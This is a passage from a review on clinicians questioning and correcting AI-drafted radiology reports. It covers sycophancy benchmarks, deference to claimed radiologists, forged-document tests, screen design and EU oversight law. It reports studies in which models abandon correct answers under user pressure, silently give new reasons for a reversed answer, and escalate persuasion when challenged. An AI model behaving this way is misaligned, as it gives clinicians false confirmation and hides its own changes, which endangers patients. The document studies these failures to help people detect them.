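*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested follow-up questioning with 192 lay people, using text rather than images. Each person answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language, first alone and then after questioning GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. They also suggested ways to cross-examine it, such as turning each possible answer into a separate true-or-false question and resetting the conversation in between.

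Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying its direct answer every time. The conversations helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but not enough to match the model. On average, the odds they gave to the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Someone who started out 50% sure would end up 82% sure of a right answer and 69% sure of a wrong one.

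Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 conversations where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model gave the right answer when the participant asked. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, combined what they had learned from several questions, or both. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, though not overall, which gives some support for asking a system to argue against its own draft.

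Doctors with an AI assistant can also make more accurate diagnoses than doctors without one. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI*, six radiology residents made 61.4% of diagnoses correctly with a chatbot that could search the web, compared with 46.5% with an ordinary internet search. This shows the chatbot was useful, but not that the residents caught its errors.

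Trials of assistants that converse about images, such as PathChat in pathology and EyeFM in eye care, have the same problem of interpretation. To isolate the value of dialogue, researchers would have to compare clinicians who can question the system with clinicians who see the same first answer but cannot question it. They would also have to report separately the cases where that first answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had no such comparison group because all their participants could question the model.

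### Counting changes in both directions

Researchers measure sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, by comparing a model's answers before and after a user disagrees. They need two rates:

harmful changes = right answers that became wrong ÷ answers that were right at first

helpful changes = wrong answers that became right ÷ answers that were wrong at first

Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the clinician asks "Are you sure?" after each answer. If 20 of the 80 right answers become wrong and 10 of the 20 wrong ones become right, the harmful rate is 25% and the helpful rate is 50%. Accuracy still falls from 80% to 70%, because the system started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. Of the 30 answers that changed, 20 had been right, so a changed answer would be poor evidence that the first was wrong.

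*EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou et al., 2025) tested 24 models on multiple-choice questions about 2,122 medical images. A wrong opinion was added to each question, using 90 prompts that imitated patients, medical students and physicians. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the user's wrong answer 46% of the time, the lowest rate among the best-known commercial models. The rate was 58% for GPT-4o, 59% for GPT-4.1 and almost 99% for LLaVA-Med, a medical model.

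These rates overstate the user's influence because they include questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 43% of the questions wrong without any prompting. If those errors were spread evenly over three wrong options, about 14 of the 46 percentage points in its rate would come from questions where it would have chosen the user's suggested answer anyway. Yuan and colleagues also kept only prompts that had swayed models in preliminary trials, so ordinary remarks from clinicians may have less effect.

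In a separate test, the researchers challenged the models' answers, sometimes supplying the correct answer and sometimes only asking for a revision. When given the correct answer, Gemini 2.0 Flash fixed 96% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 91%, but GPT-4.1 fixed only 17%. A model that often adopts a user's wrong opinion may therefore still resist a valid correction. When only asked to revise, many models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse, as in the "Are you sure?" example.

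### A remedy that works on some models

*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 4,995 questions. The researchers recorded which questions each model answered correctly, then applied seven kinds of pressure, such as an expert's correction or an emotional appeal. On average, the models abandoned 55% of their correct answers. Commercial models abandoned 44% and medical specialist models 71%. These rates are probably higher than they would be on a random set, because the researchers had selected questions on which at least one model had already given in to pressure.

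VIPER is a two-stage prompt meant to keep a model from giving in to pressure from the user. The model first writes down only the objective findings, leaving out the user's pressure, and then answers by citing those findings. In cases where a model had previously given in, VIPER preserved the correct answer 41% of the time on average, compared with 25% for a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. VIPER's results ranged from 21% for two of the models to 95% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The average was only 20% when the pressure was an expert's correction, the kind a radiologist is most likely to apply.

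Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. Pressure shifted attention towards the user's social cues, and VIPER mostly reversed the shift. But the step-by-step prompt reversed it almost as much and protected far fewer answers, so attention is at best part of the explanation. The protection rates also cover only cases where the user was wrong. A prompt that makes a model keep its answer under pressure could make it reject valid corrections too, so a hospital would need to test it with both mistaken and valid corrections.

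### Repeated pushback and forged documents

*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, October 2026) tested longer arguments. The researchers put 400 yes-or-no questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images to four open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and MedGemma-4B. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user asserted the opposite for up to ten turns. In half of the 19,200 conversations, the user also attached a fabricated prescription with the wrong answer in its "Diagnosis" field.

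When the instructions did not disclose that documents were synthetic, the models abandoned 80.1% of 6,488 correct answers. The rate ranged from 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma-4B. The user did not need a good argument to get a model to reverse its answer. Across all the conversations, 65% of reversals came at the first pushback and 99.7% within three.

The forged prescription had opposite effects on two of the models. With a user who claimed no medical authority, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reversal rate from 45.9% to 89.6%. With a user who cited specialists, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 77.7% to 50.9%. The researchers suggest that the document led Qwen3-VL-8B to recheck the image. However, the document always gave the wrong answer, so the model could have produced the same result by discounting it. Testing with genuine documents that give correct answers would help distinguish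 the two explanations.

In 915 conversations without the disclosure, a model explicitly dismissed the forged prescription as evidence and gave the correct answer, but in 40% of them it later switched away from that answer. A clinician who reads "the prescription does not change what the scan shows" still has to check whether the final answer agrees with that sentence.

These four models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and larger ones may behave differently. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues tested five commercial and open models in *Talked Out of the Truth* (August 2026): GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Small 4 and Grok 4.2 Reasoning. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure. When the wrong claim came with the question, the average share of answers that switched to it ranged from 17%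 for Gemini to 60% for Mistral. When the claim came after the model had answered, the rate ranged from 11% for Grok to 54% for Mistral.

On pathology images, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning gave way to the user in 76% of cases when the user's claim came with the question and 96% when it came after the model's answer. For Gemini, the figures were 26% and 58%. On the other three sets of questions, which covered clocks, mathematics and social stereotypes, a later challenge was on average less effective. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) cites a text-only medical study that found the same pattern. Waiting for the system's answer before disagreeing is therefore not a reliable safeguard, particularly for images.

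Choosing a model that invents little may not help either. In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai (2026) tested six small models, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored best on their measure of invented content. But it kept none of its correct answers through all three kinds of pressure: a senior radiologist's disagreement, a unanimous panel and a professional guideline. IDEFICS2 kept up to 30% but scored worse on invented content. Six models are too few to establish a general trade-off. Qwen3-VL-8B was the most resistant model in the forged-prescription study, which shows how much the ranking depends on which other models are tested and how strictly researchers define resistance.

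### Which sources a system defers to

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) examined whether a system gives more weight to a radiologist than to other software. The pilot used four Claude models acting as agents, meaning they could call other software tools. Each model first answered yes-or-no questions from the image alone, then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table counts only cases the model had answered correctly at first.

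| Model | Correct at first | Switched when the tool was wrong | Switched when the "radiologist" was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

The newer models mostly resisted the tool's false claims but still gave way to the supposed radiologist's. The label may not fully explain this difference, because the radiologist's claim appeared in the conversation as ordinary prose, while the tool's claim arrived as structured data, and only if the model called the tool. Sonnet 5 did not call it in seven of its 15 cases, so it never received the false finding in those cases. Roy and colleagues had planned to use 251 questions but ran only 20, which makes the exact rates unreliable.

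If the system agrees with nearly anything a radiologist types, its agreement is almost worthless as a second opinion, even though deferring is often sensible because the radiologist may well be right. In Islam and colleagues' experiment, flatly stating the wrong answer changed more answers on average than appealing to authority. A radiologist could therefore get the system to agree just by typing "There is no pneumothorax", without mentioning their credentials.

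### New reasons for a wrong answer

In Roy and colleagues' pilot, the written reasons almost never mentioned that the model had changed its answer. Before it was given one false claim, Opus 5 wrote that both sides of the diaphragm kept their normal dome shape. Afterwards, it wrote that the dome shape was gone in the same image, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". A clinician who saw only the second reply would not know about the reversal, and the description would look like independent support for the radiologist's opinion.

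A system can also produce new arguments without changing its answer. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 72 management consultants used GPT-4 to choose a clothing brand for investment. When they questioned its recommendation or asked it to justify it, GPT-4 responded with increasingly intense attempts to persuade them. These included appeals to trust and emotion, and large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested, according to *Validating LLM Output?* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

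The consultants' experience is a warning about open-ended challenges such as "Justify your conclusion," although choosing an investment is very different from reading an X-ray, and a radiologist can check a disputed finding against the image. An open-ended challenge invites the system to write a longer case for its answer, and Song's readers accepted more wrong suggestions when the rationales were better written. Asking "Where is the edge of the collapsed lung?" leads to a shorter reply, with a location the radiologist can check.

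### The answer depends on what the clinician types

The quality of the system's reply also depends on how well the clinician describes the findings. Severin Schramm's team at the Technical University of Munich asked four neuroradiologists, four radiology residents and four neurology or neurosurgery residents to interpret 40 difficult brain MRI scans. Each reader described the main findings in writing and listed three possible diagnoses, then revised the list after seeing suggestions from GPT-4.1. According to the preprint, *The Expertise Paradox*, the language models were given the case history and the reader's description but not the scans.

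The researchers also gave the same descriptions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports that, across the three models, the top three suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 79% to 84% of cases with the neuroradiologists' descriptions, 72% to 78% with the radiology residents', and 63% to 67% with the other residents'. Independent experts rated the neuroradiologists' descriptions as the most correct and complete. Since everyone read the same scans, the descriptions account for much of the difference in the models' accuracy.

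The least experienced readers still gained most. Neurology and neurosurgery residents listed the correct diagnosis 43% of the time before seeing GPT-4.1's suggestions and 63% afterwards. The neuroradiologists improved from 83% to 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Suggestions based on a weak description can therefore still be useful, but they cannot make up for a finding that the reader missed. If the radiologist in the invented case types only "right pleural effusion, breathless patient", a text-only model cannot detect the left pneumothorax.

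A model that receives the image could in principle notice what the description leaves out, but text can also change what the model would have reported from the image alone. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 240 chest X-ray cases, keeping the X-ray the same and changing the accompanying material. Adding a preliminary note that named the wrong finding made an average of 78% of previously correct answers wrong, and 85% of those wrong answers matched the note.

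Pointing to part of the image can also change a model's answer. When the researchers added an arrow pointing to the true abnormality, the models still abandoned 42% of their correct answers. The task was artificial because the models had to choose one of 12 labels and could not decline to answer. Without extra material, they were right on only 8% to 36% of the X-rays, so some of the correct answers they abandoned may have been lucky guesses. In a small additional test, a prompt that warned GPT-5.5 about conflicting evidence reduced reversals. The results still give clinicians a good reason not to include their own conclusion in a question meant to test it.

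How much a radiologist should type depends on the purpose of the question. A radiologist who has established the findings and wants a list of possible causes should describe the findings as fully as possible. To test whether a finding is present, the radiologist should leave out their own opinion, because the system might repeat it. In Everett's trial, GPT-4 often repeated the doctors' diagnoses after being given them.

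### Questioning the draft in the invented case

The radiologist in the invented case notes a right effusion and a possible left pneumothorax, then opens the draft. They start a new conversation before asking anything, if the software allows it, so that earlier remarks do not influence the replies.

A leading question about the comparison would be "The effusion is stable since last month, isn't it?" The system might agree, but the question already contains both the conclusion and the date. A neutral question is "Which earlier image did you receive, and what is its date?" Whatever the reply, the radiologist checks the list of files the system received. If the reply gives a date, the radiologist also looks for that study in the archive. If the system replies that there was no earlier image and the list confirms it, "unchanged" has no basis, and further questions can't provide one.

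For the pneumothorax, the leading question is "You missed a left pneumothorax, didn't you?" The system might apologise and describe a pneumothorax even if the lung were normal, so that response adds almost nothing to the radiologist's own observation. The opposite question, "There's no pneumothorax, is there?", could just as easily produce false reassurance.

The radiologist should instead ask, "Describe the edge of each lung, from top to bottom." This does not reveal which side they are worried about. Whether the system describes both lungs as fully expanded or reports a thin line near the top of the left lung, the radiologist can check the reply against that part of the image. Neither reply settles whether there is a pneumothorax, because a model can describe a plausible location without using the image. The mirage experiments showed this, and the title of a 2026 paper states the broader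 point: *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*.

If the system mentions a line that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung, the radiologist can next ask, "What else could look like that, and how would I tell the difference?" A useful reply might be that a fold of skin can produce a similar line, and that lung markings continuing beyond the line would count against a pneumothorax. The radiologist can then enlarge the image and check for those markings directly.

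The radiologist can check for consistency using a technique that Recchia and colleagues suggested to their participants. The radiologist asks, "Is there air around the left lung?" in one new conversation and "Is the left lung fully expanded against the chest wall?" in another. Two "yes" answers contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. Compatible answers are weaker evidence of accuracy than contradictory answers are of error, because the system may make the same mistake both times.

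Once a reply gives the radiologist something to check, they should stop asking and check it against the image or the record. They should also stop if the system changes its answer without new evidence or repeats the same claim with more elaborate reasons. One neutral question and one follow-up are usually enough for each disputed point. Given how quickly the models in the forged-prescription study gave in, pressing a third or fourth time is more likely to make the system agree than to produce new information.

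If the image remains unclear, the radiologist needs another view, a CT scan or a colleague's opinion rather than more questions to the system. A radiologist who can already see the pneumothorax can correct the report.

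## Designing the screen so that disagreement is easy

The screen's design affects how quickly a radiologist can correct a draft. If the software shows the draft as a block of text above a "Sign" button, agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means finding the words, deleting them and typing new ones. Designers can make disagreement faster, agreement slower, or both. Researchers have tested some of these designs with clinicians and have only proposed others.

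### What a person needs in order to object

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out four requirements for a system that people can contest. The system must explain its output, the person must have grounds for objecting, the two must have a way to interact, and the system must be able to correct whatever the person successfully disputes. A text box that lets the radiologist delete "unchanged" is not enough, because deleting the word corrects the report but does not change the system.

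Leofante and colleagues also separate three things that a person might dispute. A radiologist who says "There is a left pneumothorax" is disputing the output, and needs no explanation to do so. One who says "The system had no earlier X-ray" is disputing how the system reached its output, and has to know what it received. One who says "The system often misses small pneumothoraces" is disputing the system as a whole, and can't settle that from a single patient's report.

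Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue from the patient's position that a right to disagree is empty unless the patient also has information to argue from. They list thirteen pieces of information under four headings. The last column of the table applies each heading to the invented case.

| What the patient can contest | Information the patient needs | A question about the invented draft |
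|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Types of data used and their sources | Did the system receive an earlier X-ray? |
| Bias | The training data, who labelled it, and any tests for bias | Did the training data include patients like this one? |
| Performance | Accuracy, how testers measured it, the key indicators behind the diagnosis, the alternatives, and what would reopen the question | How often does the system miss a small pneumothorax? |
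| Division of labour | What the AI did, what health professionals did, and who is responsible | Did a radiologist search the image independently? |

Ploug and Holm do not expect doctors to recite all thirteen items to every patient, but they think doctors should tell patients when they have used an AI system's advice. They contrast their approach with "contestability by design", which is meant to help expert users challenge a system while using it.

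A radiologist needs much of the same information, but has only seconds to use it, and would soon stop noticing thirteen facts shown beside every X-ray. Facts that change from patient to patient, such as which images the system received, belong on the reporting screen. The radiologist can learn the system's general error rates in training.

Radiologists also have an advantage over most people who contest an automated decision, because they can object before signing the report, when it is easiest to correct. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to an Australian discussion paper on AI ethics and found that most treated contesting as an appeal after the decision.

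The theory has had little testing. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) describes a design framework for AI that stays open to human intervention throughout its life, but notes that nobody had validated the framework. *Rethinking the Role of AI with Physicians in Oncology* (Verma, Mlynar and colleagues, 2023) offers some support from interviews with seven medical-imaging experts. Their trust in AI depended less on whether they accepted AI in general than on their experiences of contesting it, and they wanted to supervise its results and processes personally. Seven interviews cannot show that being able to object causes trust, but they give companies a commercial reason to test whether it does.

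### What physicians did with a trial screen

*CheXplain* (2020) gives the most detailed account of designing such a screen with physicians. The researchers surveyed 38 radiologists and 39 referring physicians, the doctors who order scans. The referring physicians expected to want an explanation mainly when they thought the AI was wrong or were unsure who was right. That is a reason to show the evidence where disagreement arises and keep it collapsed elsewhere.

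Three physicians then helped design eight features, and four doctors and two medical students tested them. The six testers rated comparisons between images as the most helpful. The screen could show the patient's X-ray beside an earlier one, normal and abnormal examples of the same region, or other patients' X-rays. But two testers wrongly assumed that the AI had also analysed the earlier X-rays. A radiologist who assumed the same about the invented draft would have no reason to doubt "unchanged", so any screen that displays earlier studies should label the ones the AI never received.

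The researchers also distinguish explanation, such as showing where on the image the AI found something, from justification, which draws on outside evidence such as an earlier scan. They recommend more explanation for radiologists and more justification for referring physicians.

These findings show what people understood and liked. Participants had to describe why the AI had reached its result, but nobody measured whether they caught its mistakes. Much of the supporting information was written by hand with a radiologist's help, so a real system's might be worse. Even this much testing was unusual at the time. Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design*, reviewed 68 papers on making imaging AI transparent. Only three evaluated their systems with the intended users, and none began by studying what those users needed.

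### One statement at a time

The radiologist can accept, change or reject each statement separately instead of signing a whole draft. This makes rejecting a statement as quick as keeping it, and draws attention to each one in turn.

In *Enhancing Radiology Workflows Through Collaborative AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language model that offers suggestions while the radiologist writes. Three radiologists reported 50 chest X-rays twice, once with the suggestions and once without. The suggestions cut average writing time by 7.8%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and by 18.3% for complex reports, which was statistically significant. An automatic measure of report quality showed no decline, and the radiologists said they would like to use the tool regularly.

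In the study, radiologists who accepted more suggestions saved more time, up to 27% among those who accepted many. This gives a radiologist who is behind with the day's list an incentive to accept them. The study does not show whether the radiologists rejected the incorrect suggestions. Researchers could test whether time pressure leads radiologists to miss errors by planting some among the suggestions and comparing how many errors they catch on quiet and busy days.

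Accept and reject buttons apply only to sentences in the draft, so a radiologist can't use them to flag an omission. A radiologist who has dealt with every sentence on the screen may still feel that the work is done. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) counts omissions separately from errors that a reader can fix by changing a sentence. Radiologists found these fixable errors in 12.3% of the AI's reports and 11.0% of those written by radiologists.

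Designers can also show where each statement came from. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* describes a system, so far only a proposal, that would label drafted text by its origin, such as a measurement, a comparison with an earlier report, the output of an AI model or a finding that the radiologist has confirmed. The software would also flag claims with no support. In the invented draft, "right pleural effusion" would carry the label "AI model, current X-ray", and the software would flag "unchanged" because it has no source.

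The closest test involved written reports on whether patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI drafts on a screen that paired each section with a chart of the underlying data. They said the pairing helped them check each section, and they changed only about 8% of the content. But they reported no significant time savings, because they were responsible for the reports and had to verify everything anyway. The researchers call this an accountability paradox. It limits how much time drafting products can save, since clinicians must still make every check even though good labels can make each one faster.

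### Features that force a pause

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think it through. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose. On a reporting screen, the software might require clinicians to record a first impression before seeing the AI's draft, hide the draft for a set time, or prompt them to explain why the AI could be wrong.

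Requiring radiologists to write a first impression is most directly useful for catching omissions, because they have to search the image to write one. However, the studies of reading order gave mixed results.

A timer is simpler to build, but a clinician can wait it out without looking at the image. To collect independent readings, Sharma and colleagues hid the original report for about two minutes while radiologists recorded their own reading of each X-ray. They did not compare this delay with showing the report immediately. In routine work, a two-minute wait would take more time than a draft could save, because readers in the Aachen study needed only 88 seconds on average to write an entire report in their own words.

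The software can also hide the AI's marks until the clinician turns them on. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists designs that reader studies have commonly tested, including overlays that switch on and off, an independent first reading, and a way to record disagreement. Switching the marks off leaves a clear view of the image, but only a clinician who already has a doubt is likely to do it.

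A gentler approach is to invite the clinician to verify the answer. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians the AI's diagnosis beside four X-rays of patients with that diagnosis, so that they could compare these with the X-ray they were reading. The 69 participants, 25 of them radiologists, each read 12 chest X-rays, three with each kind of help. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was wrong on a third of them.

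| What the physicians saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and optional heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four example X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The example X-rays had no measurable effect on the cases where physicians most needed help. Those cases were hard even without AI, and each physician saw only a few of them. A more basic weakness of the design is that all four examples showed the disease the AI proposed. Four X-rays of pleural effusion may help a reader confirm an effusion, but they give no reason to look for a pneumothorax on the other side.

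### Showing the case against

Under the "judicial" protocols developed by a group at the University of Milano-Bicocca, the clinician sees two competing diagnoses, each with its own argument, and chooses between them without a recommendation from the AI.

In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tried this with 16 spine surgeons and radiologists on 18 difficult X-rays of possible spinal fractures. The clinicians first recorded their own diagnosis. They then saw two heatmaps, one supporting a fracture and one supporting no fracture, and could change their diagnosis. Fregosi (2025) reports in *How to Explain in XAI?* that accuracy did not fall overall and improved among experienced clinicians, though that improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Less experienced clinicians became slightly more confident but not significantly more accurate,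 perhaps because weighing two arguments was too much extra work. Overall, 57% of participants found the help useful.

Because the study compared clinicians with their own first reading, some of the gain could have come from looking at a hard X-ray twice, and the study cannot show whether two arguments protect against a wrong answer better than one recommendation does. The test of ten clinicians in Ud Din's review gives the idea some further support, but it too was small.

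Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, describe a study that does make the comparison, using written cases. Participants work through five cases with a single recommendation and five with competing diagnoses. For some, one system presents both sides, and for others, two systems present opposing sides. The researchers published while still collecting data, so there are no results. Everyone sees the single recommendations first, which will make any difference between the two formats harder to interpret. Fregosi expects the single recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses, and the competing ones to leave clinicians feeling more responsible for their decisions. If so, choosing competing diagnoses would mean giving up some accuracy now for engagement that might protect clinicians' skills later, and many hospitals would refuse.

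This design can also mislead clinicians, because its designers want both arguments to be persuasive, and Fregosi acknowledges that the arguments need not be factual. At least one of them supports a wrong diagnosis. Song's readers readily accepted well-written mistakes, so the risk of showing both arguments for every finding would outweigh the benefit. Showing them is safest when the clinician is already undecided and has asked to see both sides.

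A related design addresses the mistake a clinician is likely to make. In an experiment with 628 people, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared one-sided explanations with ones that contrasted the AI's choice with the choice a person would probably make. The contrasting explanations left people better at deciding on their own, with no loss of accuracy. A system that drafts reports could similarly explain why a line near the top of the lung is a skin fold when most readers would suspect a pneumothorax, but the experiment did not test that use.

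### Marking doubt and predicting disagreement

A screen can also direct attention by marking the statements most likely to be wrong. The marks help only if they are calibrated, meaning that statements marked 80% certain are right about 80% of the time. Fregosi reports that well-calibrated confidence scores made users more accurate and reduced both automation bias and undue resistance to advice. Badly calibrated scores led users to follow wrong advice or ignore good advice.

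Models differ greatly in how well they recognise a reason for doubt. When Sharma and colleagues blurred chest X-rays, three of the four models noted the poor quality every time, but MedGemma 1.5 did so only 20% of the time. With low-resolution images, the rates ranged from 12% to 90%. A hospital could run the same test before relying on a product's warnings. Certainty percentages can also confuse clinicians. One physician who helped to design CheXplain wanted to know how 90% certainty differed from 100%, so the designers showed example X-rays at different levels of probability instead.

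Another approach is to predict which cases the clinician will dispute. Sharma and colleagues trained a model to estimate, from the image alone, how often AI models and human readers would disagree about it. The average prediction was 35.1%, and the observed rate was 32.3%. However, a model that predicted 35% for every image would match the observed rate equally well and be useless for choosing which cases to flag. The researchers suggest using such predictions to flag or withhold the AI's output, but they have not tested this with clinicians.

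To choose cases, a predictor has to rank them. A common measure of how well it does this is the AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen disputed case higher than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reached only 0.58 when predicting whether physicians would disagree about open-ended medical answers, and cites earlier work that reached 0.78 for disagreement about grading retinal images. A draft report contains both gradable findings and free prose, so disputes may be easier to predict for some sentences than for others.

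Having a second AI model check the first is no substitute for a clinician's review. For pneumothorax, the AI models that Sharma and colleagues tested disagreed with one another 20.9% of the time and with human readers 34.0% of the time. Two models can therefore agree with each other while both disagree with the radiologist.

### The objection that friction wastes time

Hospitals buy drafting software largely to save time, and every pause reduces that saving. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), expert radiologists took about 5.5 minutes to report an abnormal X-ray by hand and 2.5 minutes with AI. That three-minute saving leaves room for a short check, but Pellegrini and colleagues measured a saving of only 7.8%, which leaves hardly any.

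*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking people why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than standard explanations did. The features that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A radiologist who has to give a reason fifty times a day may start giving perfunctory ones.

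Clinicians' habits also change as they use a product. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Over time, they disagreed much less often when the AI reported a clot, and those who had disagreed most changed the most. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have just stopped challenging it. Either way, a design that prompts careful checking in a two-hour experiment may not do so a year later.

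Most extra checks are best reserved for selected drafts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and that an extra check takes 40 seconds. Checking every draft would take about 11 hours. If a flag picks out 60 of the 100 faulty drafts and 135 of the 900 sound ones, checking only those 195 would take just over two hours. Flagging 195 drafts at random would catch only about 20 of the faulty ones. However, 40 faulty drafts would still get no extra check. Many of those errors may be omissions, because a flag based on the system's uncertainty cannot cover a finding the system did not detect.

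Breast screening provides evidence for this approach. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. If they agreed not to recall the woman but the AI flagged the image as suspicious, an arbitrator reviewed it. This extra step found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with very few additional recalls. The review also describes software that compares a radiologist's dictated report with the AI's findings and raises an alert only when they differ. It warns that too many false alarms would undermine trust.

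The right amount of friction also depends on the workplace. For *It depends* (2024), Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues held 19 design sessions with 13 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya. They concluded that designers have to fit the AI to the clinic, the user's experience and the situation by adjusting what it does, which findings it covers, how readily it flags them and how it explains them. Two of the Kenyan sites had only one radiologist, so a rule that sends disputed cases to a colleague would not work there.

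### A screen for the invented case

A sensible compromise is to have clinicians give a very short first impression of every X-ray and to save all other steps for cases where they disagree with the AI. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and it would need a trial with planted errors before a hospital relied on it.

When the radiologist opens the X-ray, the software keeps the draft report hidden. A line above the image lists what the system received: one chest X-ray from today, one line of history and no earlier study. The radiologist searches both lungs and dictates "right effusion, left pneumothorax". This step might add about 12 seconds, judging by the Aachen figures. The radiologist can skip it in an emergency, and the software records that they did.

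The draft then opens beside the image, with "Right pleural effusion, unchanged" split into two claims. The effusion matches the radiologist's note, so the radiologist doesn't need to click on it. The software highlights "unchanged" because the AI had no earlier study, and lets the radiologist delete the word, rewrite it or search the archive. If the archive holds an old X-ray, the software shows it next to the new one under the label "The AI did not receive this image". The radiologist compares the two and writes the result.

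Below the draft's last sentence, the screen lists anything in the radiologist's note that the draft lacks. Here it shows "Left pneumothorax: in your note, missing from the draft", with a button that adds the finding to the report. The list depends only on the note and the draft, so it includes the pneumothorax even though the system never detected it.

The radiologist may also spot the pneumothorax only after reading the draft, so an "Add missing finding" button stays beside the accept and reject controls. They press it, click on the edge of the left lung and dictate "small left pneumothorax". The software inserts the sentence and labels the change as an omission by the AI, to distinguish it from changes of wording. If the radiologist is unsure, they can open the arguments for a pneumothorax and for a skin fold, along with an enlarged view of that part of the lung.

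If the radiologist misses the pneumothorax, this screen will not show that anything is wrong, and only a separate detector or another reader could still find it.

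## Overruling the system: authority, liability and records

A well-designed screen lets a radiologist delete the word "unchanged" in a second, but the radiologist also needs the authority to delete it and some confidence that they won't be fired or sued for doing so. The report goes out under their name, which seems to give them that authority. But a hospital that bought the software to save time may not welcome frequent corrections, and a court may one day ask why a radiologist rejected a warning that turned out to be right. By December 2026, lawmakers had done more to ensure that the software can be corrected than to protect the people who make the corrections.

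### The European power to disregard an output

The EU's AI Act explicitly lets people overrule AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under its rule on human oversight (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*), the company that supplies such a system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. Those overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation, decide not to use the system, or stop it.

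For the invented draft, the radiologist would have to be able to delete "unchanged", add the pneumothorax, or discard the draft and dictate a new report. However, Article 14 governs how companies design and supply their systems. It doesn't prevent a hospital from disciplining a radiologist who overrides the system too often, or settle who pays if an override is wrong.

The AI Act also requires suppliers to do little about automation bias beyond helping users stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the focus on the supplier neglects how the system's design and the context in which people use it cause the bias. A supplier could warn radiologists about automation bias in training, but a hospital could then give them too little time per X-ray for the warning to make a difference.

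Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date it applies to them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. The vast majority of AI medical devices meet this condition, including diagnostic imaging software, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

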